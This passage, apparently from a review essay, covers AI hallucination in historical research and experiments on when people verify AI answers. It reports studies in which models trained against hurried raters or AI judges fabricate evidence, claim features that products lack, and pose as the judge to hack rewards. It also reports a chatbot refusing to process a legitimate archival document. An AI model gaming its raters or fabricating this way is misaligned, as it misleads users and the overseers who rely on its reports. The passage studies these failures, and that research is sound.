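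"Present" is the right answer to 47% of the questions, so a model could do fairly well by always giving it. To prevent this, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on each of the four answers. Always answering "present" then scores 25%, the same as guessing. The models scored between 33.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 46.0% (GPT-4 Turbo). Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists plain accuracy, which was 53% for GPT-4 Turbo and 44% for GPT-3.5, below the 47% that GPT-3.5 would have scored by always answering "present".

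On a simpler version with only "present" and "absent", the best model, GPT-4o, scored 63.2%, where guessing gets 50%. That is about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score, the same as GPT-4o managed on the full version, so the distinction between direct and inferred evidence does not explain the low scores.

| Region or period | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2% | 49.4% |
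| Europe | 44.4% | 43.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 40.8% |
| Oceania | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| 8000–6000 BCE | 55.3% | 40.7% |
| 1500–1000 BCE | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| 0–500 CE | 45.5% | 46.3% |
| 1500–2000 CE | 38.7% | 39.7% |

The scores for Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa fit the usual pattern, in which models are less accurate on places with less written about them, but the scores for periods do not. GPT-4 Turbo did worst on the most recent and best-documented centuries, and these were GPT-4o's second-lowest score, after the period before 8000 BCE. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models handle the limited knowledge of early periods well but have trouble with the complexity of later ones. Questions about early periods may also be easier to guess, because a model can infer that a Neolithic village had no law courts without being trained on any text about that village.

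The benchmark may understate the differences between regions, because the Seshat team worked mostly from English-language scholarship, which the models are also most likely to have seen in training. The team is adding sources in other languages and expects this to make the benchmark harder. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), a study of Polish school-leaving exams, cites some evidence for this from HiBenchLLM, a 2025 successor, which found that models do worse on non-Anglophone content, including French. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history benchmarks and found that performance falls sharply from Western to global topics, and again from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

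*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) has the most useful human comparison. It tests leading models and about 20 history professors and doctoral students, working with or without reference books, on ProHist-Bench, an expert-curated benchmark based on the Chinese imperial examinations. The best models were competitive at historical reasoning but lagged far behind the historians with books at explaining terms and answering factual questions. Fabrication is most likely in those two tasks because the model has to produce a specific name or date.

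Nobody seems to have published HiST-LLM scores for current models. The Stanford page still lists only the original seven models, and the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (June 2026) notes that nobody has systematically evaluated reasoning models on historical tasks. Current models would almost certainly beat 46%, especially with web search, but the margin is a guess.

The historian Lorna Waddington has tested recent chatbots on Nazi-era sources. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) reports asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938. ChatGPT named Julius Streicher as the author, but he was the publisher, and Ernst Hiemer wrote it. In the same session, it correctly pointed to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary. In a later session, it said Goebbels had never mentioned the book.

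These are one specialist's examples and don't show how often such errors happen. Waddington also credits AI with finding Japanese foreign ministry records and cutting the time needed to build archival databases from months to days. But Waddington says, "The failures are visible only to the people who least need the tool." Specialists who can recognise bad leads get much more out of good ones than other users do.

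### When nobody knows

A single diary entry would refute the claim that Goebbels never mentioned the book, but confirming it requires reading the whole diary. An invented letter is the reverse case, because refuting it takes the full search. A model's report that no source exists can therefore take as much work to check as an invented letter, even though it sounds more cautious.

Many things about the past went unrecorded, and specialists disagree about others, so sometimes the right answer is to say that the matter is uncertain. Hauser and colleagues give the example of the Roman Empire's peak population, for which estimates range from 50 million to more than 150 million. A model that confidently gives one figure is misleading, even if a respected historian supports that figure.

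Seshat records which facts are unknown or disputed, but HiST-LLM leaves these out and uses only the four answers, so it can't test whether a model would recognise a question that nobody can answer. Some of the answers it accepts as correct are also provisional. Experts had reviewed about 14,000 of the 36,000 records, and research assistants had coded the rest under supervision. The team expects expert review to change fewer than 5% of them.

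The best models rejected nearly all the invented bacterial names in the earlier test, so the ICRC's notice goes too far in stating that generative AI always produces an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. The researchers who ran that test knew the right answers in advance. With archives, however, a specialist has to establish that the sources don't contain the answer before anyone can mark a model's "not known" as correct, so good test questions of this kind take a lot of specialist work to write.

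### Assistants built into archives

Some archives now offer AI assistants. The European Parliament's archives have Archibot, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, and the National Library of Luxembourg has a similar tool for its digitised collections. The US National Archives has piloted another. All three use retrieval and cite the documents behind each answer.

Such a tool could make some checks much easier. It can find documents that share a theme but no keywords, and the reader can open the cited document to see whether it supports the answer. At the University of Michigan, Jesse Johnston and Meghan Courtney had students compare keyword search with a tool that takes plain-language questions about the archive's collection descriptions. Courtney told Hindi that AI could help people who find archives intimidating start using them. *AI for Archival Research?* (McQuirter, 2026) reports that even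 general chatbots bring new researchers to the Hagley Library in Delaware, though they also lead people to look for items that don't exist or that staff have not yet processed.

The assistants are much less useful for showing that a document does not exist. In 2024 Archibot searched only 75,000 quality-checked files out of 1.5 million, and based each answer on at most ten of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a document exists and that, if it does, it is equally likely to be any of the 1.5 million. Even a perfect search of the 75,000 that found nothing would lower that chance only to 49%. Someone who reads "I found no such document" in a fluent answer on the archive's own website may well conclude that the document does not exist.

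An assistant can also miss a document because the model refuses to handle it. Waddington uploaded the record of Hitler's conference with his commanders in November 1939. The chatbot identified the record's title and date, then stopped and claimed it could not process the document. If an archive's assistant did this during a search, the user could not tell whether the document was blocked or missing.

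Critics object most to assistants that answer historical questions instead of finding documents. The European Parliament's archives invited the public to chat directly with the documents, and suggested asking its assistant, Archibot, what the Maastricht Treaty was. An answer of a few paragraphs doesn't show how the software chose its sources, what they leave out or where they conflict, and the same question can produce a different answer the next day. Julia Corrin, the university archivist at Carnegie Mellon, stresses that which documents sit next to each other is itself information, and worries that AI will favour whatever is easiest for a model to parse. Warnings that the tool makes mistakes don't help much, because most users have no independent way to recognise them.

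The objection is weaker for readers who open the cited documents, as it was for lawyers who read the cases they cited. People also misread archives long before chatbots existed. But archives could avoid much of the trouble by having the assistant return a list of documents, with a short summary if the user wants one, and a statement of what it searched. A line such as "No match in 75,000 of 1.5 million files" would show the user how much is left to check.

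## Experiments on when people check an AI's answer

People can fail to catch a false claim in three ways. They may not check, as when Peter LoDuca signed the brief in *Mata* without opening any of the cases it cited. They may check badly, as when Steven Schwartz searched for *Varghese*, found nothing and assumed the case was unpublished. Or they may be unable to check, as when the cited source is a Red Cross file that stays closed until 2035. Most experiments record only whether a person accepted a wrong answer, not which of these was the reason.

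### Mazes of different sizes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people check less when checking takes more effort. Their work predates the wide use of chatbots, and their "AI" was a simulation whose answers they controlled. Across five studies, 731 people recruited online looked at mazes with four possible exits, and the AI suggested one exit. In most studies it was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted line from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. The researchers mainly measured the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts as right (the false approval rate), which they call overreliance.

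The first study used small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) and large (50 by 50) mazes. When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong exits on the medium mazes than on the small ones. Adding the highlighted line made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, but it lowered the false approval rate on large ones. The researchers had expected it to help on the medium mazes too.

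They explain these results by saying that people weigh the benefits of checking against its burdens, much as in the earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile, but with mental effort as the main burden. The line saves almost no work on a small maze, which is easy to solve anyway. On the largest maze, following a line is far less work than finding a route, so more people check.

The account also implies that explanations will fail if they are hard to check. In the second study, the AI described its path in words ("left, left, up, right") instead of drawing it. The words contained the same information as the line, but people accepted more wrong exits than with the line, and about as many as with no explanation. In the third study, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

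In the fourth study, 114 people worked on the largest mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher. Someone who accepts a wrong exit may have tried to trace the path and got lost, or may not have tried. A higher bonus doesn't make a maze easier, so at least some of the errors at 1 cent must have come from people who had decided not to make the effort.

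Mazes are a favourable case for explanations because everything a checker needs is on the screen, checking takes no expertise, and a wrong path can always be detected. But a chatbot's explanation of why an invented beetle is real could look just like its explanation for a real one.

### Explanations that persuade

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations that a real model had written. They used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that OpenAI has since replaced. Each of 80 people judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection whose writers had used Wikipedia to make claims that would fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

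The researchers divided people into five groups of 16 and showed each group a different kind of help. ChatGPT wrote its explanations after receiving the same ten Wikipedia paragraphs that some participants saw, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
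| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations, 73% with paragraphs and 59% with neither. They took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with paragraphs. But when the explanation was wrong, people agreed with it 65% of the time and were right less often than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. People who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself, which presumably happens less often with better models.

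The group that saw both the paragraphs and the explanation spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they evidently read the evidence. But when the explanation was wrong, they judged only 43% of claims correctly, not significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. Showing arguments for both sides removed most of the harm from wrong explanations but also much of the benefit from right ones.

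Going by the table, people judge more claims correctly with explanations than with paragraphs if ChatGPT is wrong about fewer than roughly 30% of the claims. Explanations would therefore look better on average with a better model, but people would still miss most of its errors if they kept trusting it as they did here. Explanations would do the most harm where models are often wrong, such as on long-tail facts.

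In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with a newer model and more people. They gave 162 members of the public 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and another an AI's explanation of the answer.

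| What people could open | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 98% | 60% |

The last two columns are approximate, calculated from the overall accuracy and the share of answers people accepted, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, but the false approval rate more than doubled with AI explanations. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this increase because most of the answers were right, and people with explanations accepted nearly all of those.

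Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which people did not open the help, so these results again mostly reflect poor checking rather than a lack of checking. The results may exaggerate the damage an honest AI checker would do, because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would assess whether the answer was correct. The experiment is a better guide to what happens when a model defends its own fabrication, as ChatGPT did when Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real. It also matters for RLHF, because raters persuaded in this way would reward wrong answers.

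For short facts, such as the location of a study, all three groups were about equally accurate. But for lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. A reader has to combine several parts of the text to check a summary, much as a lawyer does to check whether a decision supports the sentence that cites it.

### Who opens the sources

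Both of those experiments put the evidence at most one click away. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people go looking for it. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. People could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

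People opened at least one page for a little over 60% of the questions, but their habits varied widely. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. In the earlier arithmetic, a sensible person checks the claims most likely to be false, but these people evidently could not tell which those were.

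People who said they trusted chatbots checked other sources less often. They opened ordinary web pages somewhat more often for questions they rated as hard for a chatbot, and were also more likely to reject its answers to those questions, including the correct ones. However, they rated the questions after answering them, so what they found while checking may have influenced their ratings.

Opening more web pages did not make people more accurate, probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict. One question was which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. Recent statistics point to Colombia, but the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, and Wikipedia's article on the most biodiverse countries also ranked Venezuela above Colombia. Someone who checked there would have become more confident in the wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues think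 people often stopped at the first source that agreed with the chatbot. This is plausible, but the extension recorded only which pages people visited, not what they read there.

They also suggest checking with another AI, because people who did this more were more accurate. The evidence for that advice is weak, because a given person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted other AI tools more than usual. People who use several tools may simply be better at such questions. Davidson and colleagues found that models tend to accept the same false statements, which is another reason for caution.

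Half the participants had a version of the chatbot that used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" They checked about as often as the others but agreed with its wrong answers more. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they had decided what to trust.

This experiment probably overstates how much people check in ordinary life. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew their browsing was being recorded. Every question also came with a search button, and the participants' only task was to answer correctly.

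Outside experiments, most of the evidence is self-reported. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. Some didn't check because the task was unimportant, and others because checking would defeat the purpose of using AI. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Some had checked at first and stopped once they came to trust the answers, as expected if people weigh the effort of checking against how often the model seems to be wrong.

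About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who rely on suspicion may miss errors that are hard to spot. This is a serious problem with invented names, which rarely look suspicious.

People's reports of checking selectively may also be unreliable. When Yazan and colleagues asked their 199 participants how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked under certain conditions. But 145 of the 199 had opened ordinary web pages for either every question or none.

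### Warnings and specialists

Many companies and public bodies now offer chatbots that advise customers, patients or staff, usually with a warning that the answers may be wrong. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies relevant to whether users of these chatbots notice errors. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, trying to verify it, verifying it successfully, and relying on it. All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. Most of the studies therefore cannot show whether people who accepted a wrong answer had tried to check it.

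General warnings had weak and mixed effects. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, one of the 18 studies, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they took its advice on diagnoses. One reason may be that people already know this. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. A general warning also does not help people decide which answers to check or make checking easier.

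Links to sources worked better, and Blanchard and colleagues think this is because the links make checking easier. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail also helped them catch errors. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. These results fit the maze experiments, in which explanations helped only when they made errors much easier to see.

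None of these experiments shows how often a specialist would catch a false claim that only a specialist can check. Vasconcelos, Si, Yazan and Irons all recruited participants online. The mazes needed no outside knowledge, the news articles contained the answers to questions about them, and anyone could in principle answer the other questions by searching the web. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a study by Bean and colleagues that involved an expert field, medicine, but 1,298 lay participants. They worked through ten medical scenarios, some with a language model and others with their usual resources. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them.

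In the review, the participants closest to specialists are Kıyak's medical students and management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Blanchard and colleagues take the consultants' results as evidence that even experts may struggle to tell where an AI performs poorly. Both studies examined reliance but not checking. None of the 18 studies appears to have observed practising lawyers, doctors or scientists checking claims in their own field.

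Specialists might do much better than the public. They can check an answer faster, they know what a wrong one looks like, and they usually have more at stake than a 50-cent bonus. Irons and colleagues expect that professionals who curate data might be less willing to accept an AI's explanation, and call for experiments to test this. But specialists are also busy. The lawyer in *Farris* spent six hours on a brief and left false quotations in it, and both specialists who reviewed the insect manuscript for *Zoodiversity* approved it despite its invented references. Somebody eventually caught the errors in these cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often specialists miss such errors.

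Researchers could test this directly by inserting invented names into a species list, as they have done to test models, and recording which names taxonomists look up, how long they search and what they conclude. The experiment would mainly require the specialists' time.

### When people cannot check

Experiments rarely show what people do when they cannot check, because researchers usually choose questions whose answers participants can find. Si and colleagues created this situation by accident when the ten Wikipedia paragraphs lacked some of the evidence needed to judge 18.5% of their claims. People were less accurate on those claims. One participant found only a couple of Bee Gees tours in the paragraphs but still accepted the false claim that the band had toured eleven times.

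Some people may reject answers they cannot confirm. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw only three paragraphs accepted fewer answers than people with the full article, especially when the answer was a list or a summary. The researchers tentatively suggest that the paragraphs sometimes contained too little to confirm an answer. If so, people who saw only the paragraphs were good at catching errors partly because they also rejected correct answers.

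In many places, people have trouble reaching the sources at all. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. About 85% said they checked answers against other sources, typically just one and most often Google. Among people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, 91.5% checked, compared with 80.8% of the others. People who complained of slow loading or a weak internet signal checked less often than the others (80.7% compared with 87.2%). That difference could easily be due to chance, but it would make sense, because checking an answer online uses the same poor connection.

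Oyemike and colleagues cite earlier research on other obstacles to checking, including a shortage of local reference works, paywalled journals and expensive mobile data, but their survey did not measure how much these prevent it. They also did not ask whether people who checked could tell if the answer was right, so someone who searched and reached a paywall would count as having checked. Participants were recruited mostly through social media and professional networks, 95% were under 35, and 85% had at least some higher education, so people with worse access to sources are probably underrepresented.

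Paywalls and gaps in free collections also limit checking in richer countries. Liu and colleagues found that free collections of American court decisions often lack the official page numbers, which limits how well software can verify citations to a particular page. A litigant who relies on these collections has the same problem. A warning or a larger reward might persuade them to search harder, but they would still need a printed volume or a paid database to confirm the page.

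## A disputed experiment on training against hurried judges

If the raters in RLHF don't have time to check answers fully, training may favour answers that only look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reported faults in the study's code, and they think these faults produced much of the measured effect.

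### Correctness, human rating and proxy

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores for an answer. Developers care about its true correctness, but establishing that takes experts with no time limit. The human rating is the score one person gives in the time available. The proxy is an automatic score that imitates human ratings, which developers need because training uses far more scores than people could supply. Training directly raises only the proxy. If a model exploits a flaw that only the proxy has, people will notice the bad output and reject it. But a proxy trained on human ratings may have the same weaknesses as people, and then the same trick raises both scores.

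A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive to be convincing can be. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, or 65% overall. Raising accuracy to 60% would raise approval to 70%. If accuracy stayed the same but the wrong answers became convincing enough for raters to approve 65% of them, approval would rise to 77.5%. Reaching that rate through accuracy alone would require getting 75% of answers right. Where a model has no way to find the right answer, as with many long-tail facts, it can raise its approval only by being more convincing.

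### The experiment

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. In the second task, from the APPS benchmark, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's unit tests (small automatic checks). Problems had an average of 34 tests each.

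Wen and colleagues used two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for the questions and Deepseek-Coder for the programs. They trained two versions of the question-answering model. One used a task-specific reward that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other used a general reward from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two models. For programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a proxy. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. This rule matched people's verdicts almost as well as people matched each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63).

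The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage on screen, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training. The researchers used these verdicts to measure the effect of training, not as the reward.

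| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. If it stayed exactly the same, the first two columns show whether the extra approvals went to right or wrong outputs. Approving another wrong output raises both approval and the judges' error rate, while approving another right one raises approval but lowers the error rate. For programs, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. For questions with the task-specific reward, the error rate rose more than approval, so judges must also have rejected more right answers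 than before.

With two options, guessing gives an error rate of 50%. The readers did only slightly better than that at the start, which is unsurprising, since few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, they did worse than guessing. Neither the readers nor the programmers were putting in less effort, since readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

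The model fabricated evidence both before and after training, but judges found the later fabrications more convincing. For a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with what Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which gave the error away. Its arguments were more consistent after training.

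Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that the programmers looked for first. So the programmers relied on their own tests, and many wrong programs passed them. One passed all of its judge's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its structure was clear enough for judges to find the mistake.

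In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of the proxy. Accuracy rose, and the false approval rate rose much less than with the proxy. This is good evidence that the proxy, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong outputs more convincing.

### Faults in the code

Chandna and colleagues wanted to build on this work. When they ran the published code with the general reward, the proxy score rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time. These results led them to look at what the models had been shown.

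They found that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. A model trained on those questions can do little better than guess and then make the guess sound good.

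With both rewards, the proxy scored an argument from the question, the two answers and the argument itself, without the story. It therefore couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones or identify the right answer. The model usually can't find the right answer either, so the two faults together remove most of the benefit of being right.

The fault in the programming task was milder. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would partly explain why judges found them hard to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect on programs.

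The original team replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real raters don't have time to check a long article for every answer and a proxy without the article imitates them. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, though the leading companies probably have the resources to avoid it. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices and presents its set-up as standard practice. A table in the paper's appendix lists the proxy's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the model's inputs, although the model received part of it, so a reader could not have learned from the table what the proxy saw.

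The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, which the paper claimed to show, because a developer who noticed that most training questions were unanswerable would fix them. But it is a fair, if extreme, imitation of cases like a question about an obscure beetle, where the model doesn't know the answer and the rater won't open the source. It was also extreme in that the model had to choose A or B and couldn't say that it didn't know.

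### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the proxy, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. The scoring instructions they gave the proxy also identified which quotations matched the story word for word, so an invented quotation could lower the model's reward. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the proxy score. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

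To find out which change mattered, they put both faults back but kept the new model and the reasoning step. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the story accounted for most of the difference in accuracy. But accuracy did not fall as the proxy score rose, so by their definition the model was no longer exploiting the proxy, even with both faults present. The new model or the reasoning step must therefore have helped end the exploitation, which contradicts their summary, where they attribute it entirely to the two faults.

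Their definition is also stricter than the original claim. Wen and colleagues argued that approval rises without a matching rise in accuracy, which can happen even if accuracy does not fall. The run with the faults restored may fit this description, but nobody showed its answers to human judges.

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat any of the human judging, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They consider it clearly true that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users. But they doubt that the original experiment can show how much of this happens with feedback from paid annotators, who do a different job.

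Even if the critics are right, the 45 judges approved many more wrong outputs from these particular models after training, although they had the passage in front of them or could test the program. The programming result is more useful because most of the problems were intact and the reward resembled how people actually checked.

### Experiments with other set-ups

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes shopping experiments in which a chatbot had the information it needed to be honest. It could see a table of product features that the shopper could not, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. A larger model played the shopper and rated each conversation, and the researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings. As training went on, ratings rose while the real benefit to the shopper fell. For comparison, the researchers trained a second chatbot on ratings given after the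 shopper had learned whether the product met the shopper's requirement.

They then tested both chatbots with 200 people. Satisfaction immediately after the conversation was nearly the same, 3.74 out of 5 for the first chatbot and 3.69 for the second. But 64% of the first chatbot's buyers regretted their purchase, compared with 23% of the second's. On a scale where an unsuitable product scores −1, no purchase scores 0 and the cheapest suitable product scores 1, the first chatbot averaged −0.16 and the second 0.43. Delaying the rating helps because people can learn from the outcome what they would otherwise have had to check. A delay wouldn't help with an invented species name if nobody ever learned that the name was false.

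In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured what a chatbot based on Llama 3 claimed about products before and after training. When the table did not specify a feature, the share of answers claiming the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%, while the share treating it as unknown fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. When the table showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated what the model internally represented as true, which changed much less than its answers to shoppers. So training against raters who couldn't check taught this model to fabricate, even though it had access to the table. However, the training ratings were simulated, and both papers come from largely the same team.

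Other researchers have used mathematics because they can check an AI judge's verdict against the known answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on its own judgements of its answers to school maths problems. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed near 20%. The new errors also fooled judges from other companies, and 55% of the wrong answers got past a panel of three different models that all had to agree. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval did not inflate.

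Accuracy was only 20% because Zhou had stopped the model from reasoning step by step. With reasoning, it got 84% right before this training, and the gap between approval and accuracy afterwards was about 9 percentage points instead of 74. Zhou points out that this gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Training against a weak judge can therefore produce the largest gap on subjects where a model is usually wrong, such as obscure facts.

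Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models against AI judges in 12 pairings. Approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. One approved answer worked correctly through a problem about people drawing 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Better judges were fooled less, but even the best judge's approval of wrong answers rose from about a fifth to about half. Rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but made no detectable difference to the smaller one, so bad judging does not explain why the smaller model did not improve.

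The most realistic training set-up is in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. This Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy rose to a peak of about 73%, then fell while the reward kept climbing. Late in training, nearly all the model's answers included comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. In fields without an answer key, a developer watching only the reward would not know when to stop training.

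### Cheaper ways to keep the judge honest

Kenton and colleagues reduced the damage by training the same model to act as a critic that attacks each answer before the judge decides. Accuracy peaked at about 75% and mostly stayed there, compared with a peak of 77% when they rewarded true answers. The critic made checking easier by pointing the judge to possible errors, but it also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won by writing long criticisms, and against a weaker judge it routinely invented quotations from the answer it was criticising.

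Zhou had the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the model's, which cut the false approval rate from 72% to about 1%. This amounts to doing the full check every time. The method works for school mathematics because the judge can solve the problems, but a judge that couldn't solve them would reject right answers too.

A few full checks may be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy collapsed late in training while its reward kept rising. Including true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. If this also works for facts that only specialists can check, developers could afford to have specialists answer a small sample of the training questions. Nobody seems to have tried it with such facts.

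Some experiments deliberately train models to persuade, so they provide less evidence about ordinary RLHF. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded small models for convincing an AI juror to convict defendants in historical London trials. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications, so at least some of the increase was probably not deliberate deception. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) similarly found that training models to win over simulated audiences slightly improved performance and sharply increased deception and disinformation.

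Neither the original experiment nor these later ones used ratings from time-limited people as the training reward. A proper test would give the model and the proxy the full sources, then train one model on ratings from people given a few minutes per answer and a second on ratings from specialists who had checked everything. It would also allow "I don't know" as an answer. Other people would then judge both models' wrong answers. The specialists' ratings would probably be the most expensive part, which is also why developers rely on hurried raters.

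## Training a model to say it does not know

When a model answers "I don't know," which researchers call abstention, it makes no claim for anyone to check. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model did not have this option. A model that always abstains never fabricates but is useless, and one that abstains too often leaves people to do research it could have saved them.

### Facts that appear only once in training

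Even a model trained only on true sentences will invent facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this by turning a language model into a classifier. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and come from the same source as the training text, while the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The classifier labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. The error rates of the model and the classifier are then related as follows:

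*error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − V/E − δ*

*V/E* is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of wrong ones. For a birthday it is only 1/364, because one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, *δ*, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and how often such statements occur in real text. Training on text prediction keeps *δ* small, because training would raise or lower those probabilities if that improved the predictions.

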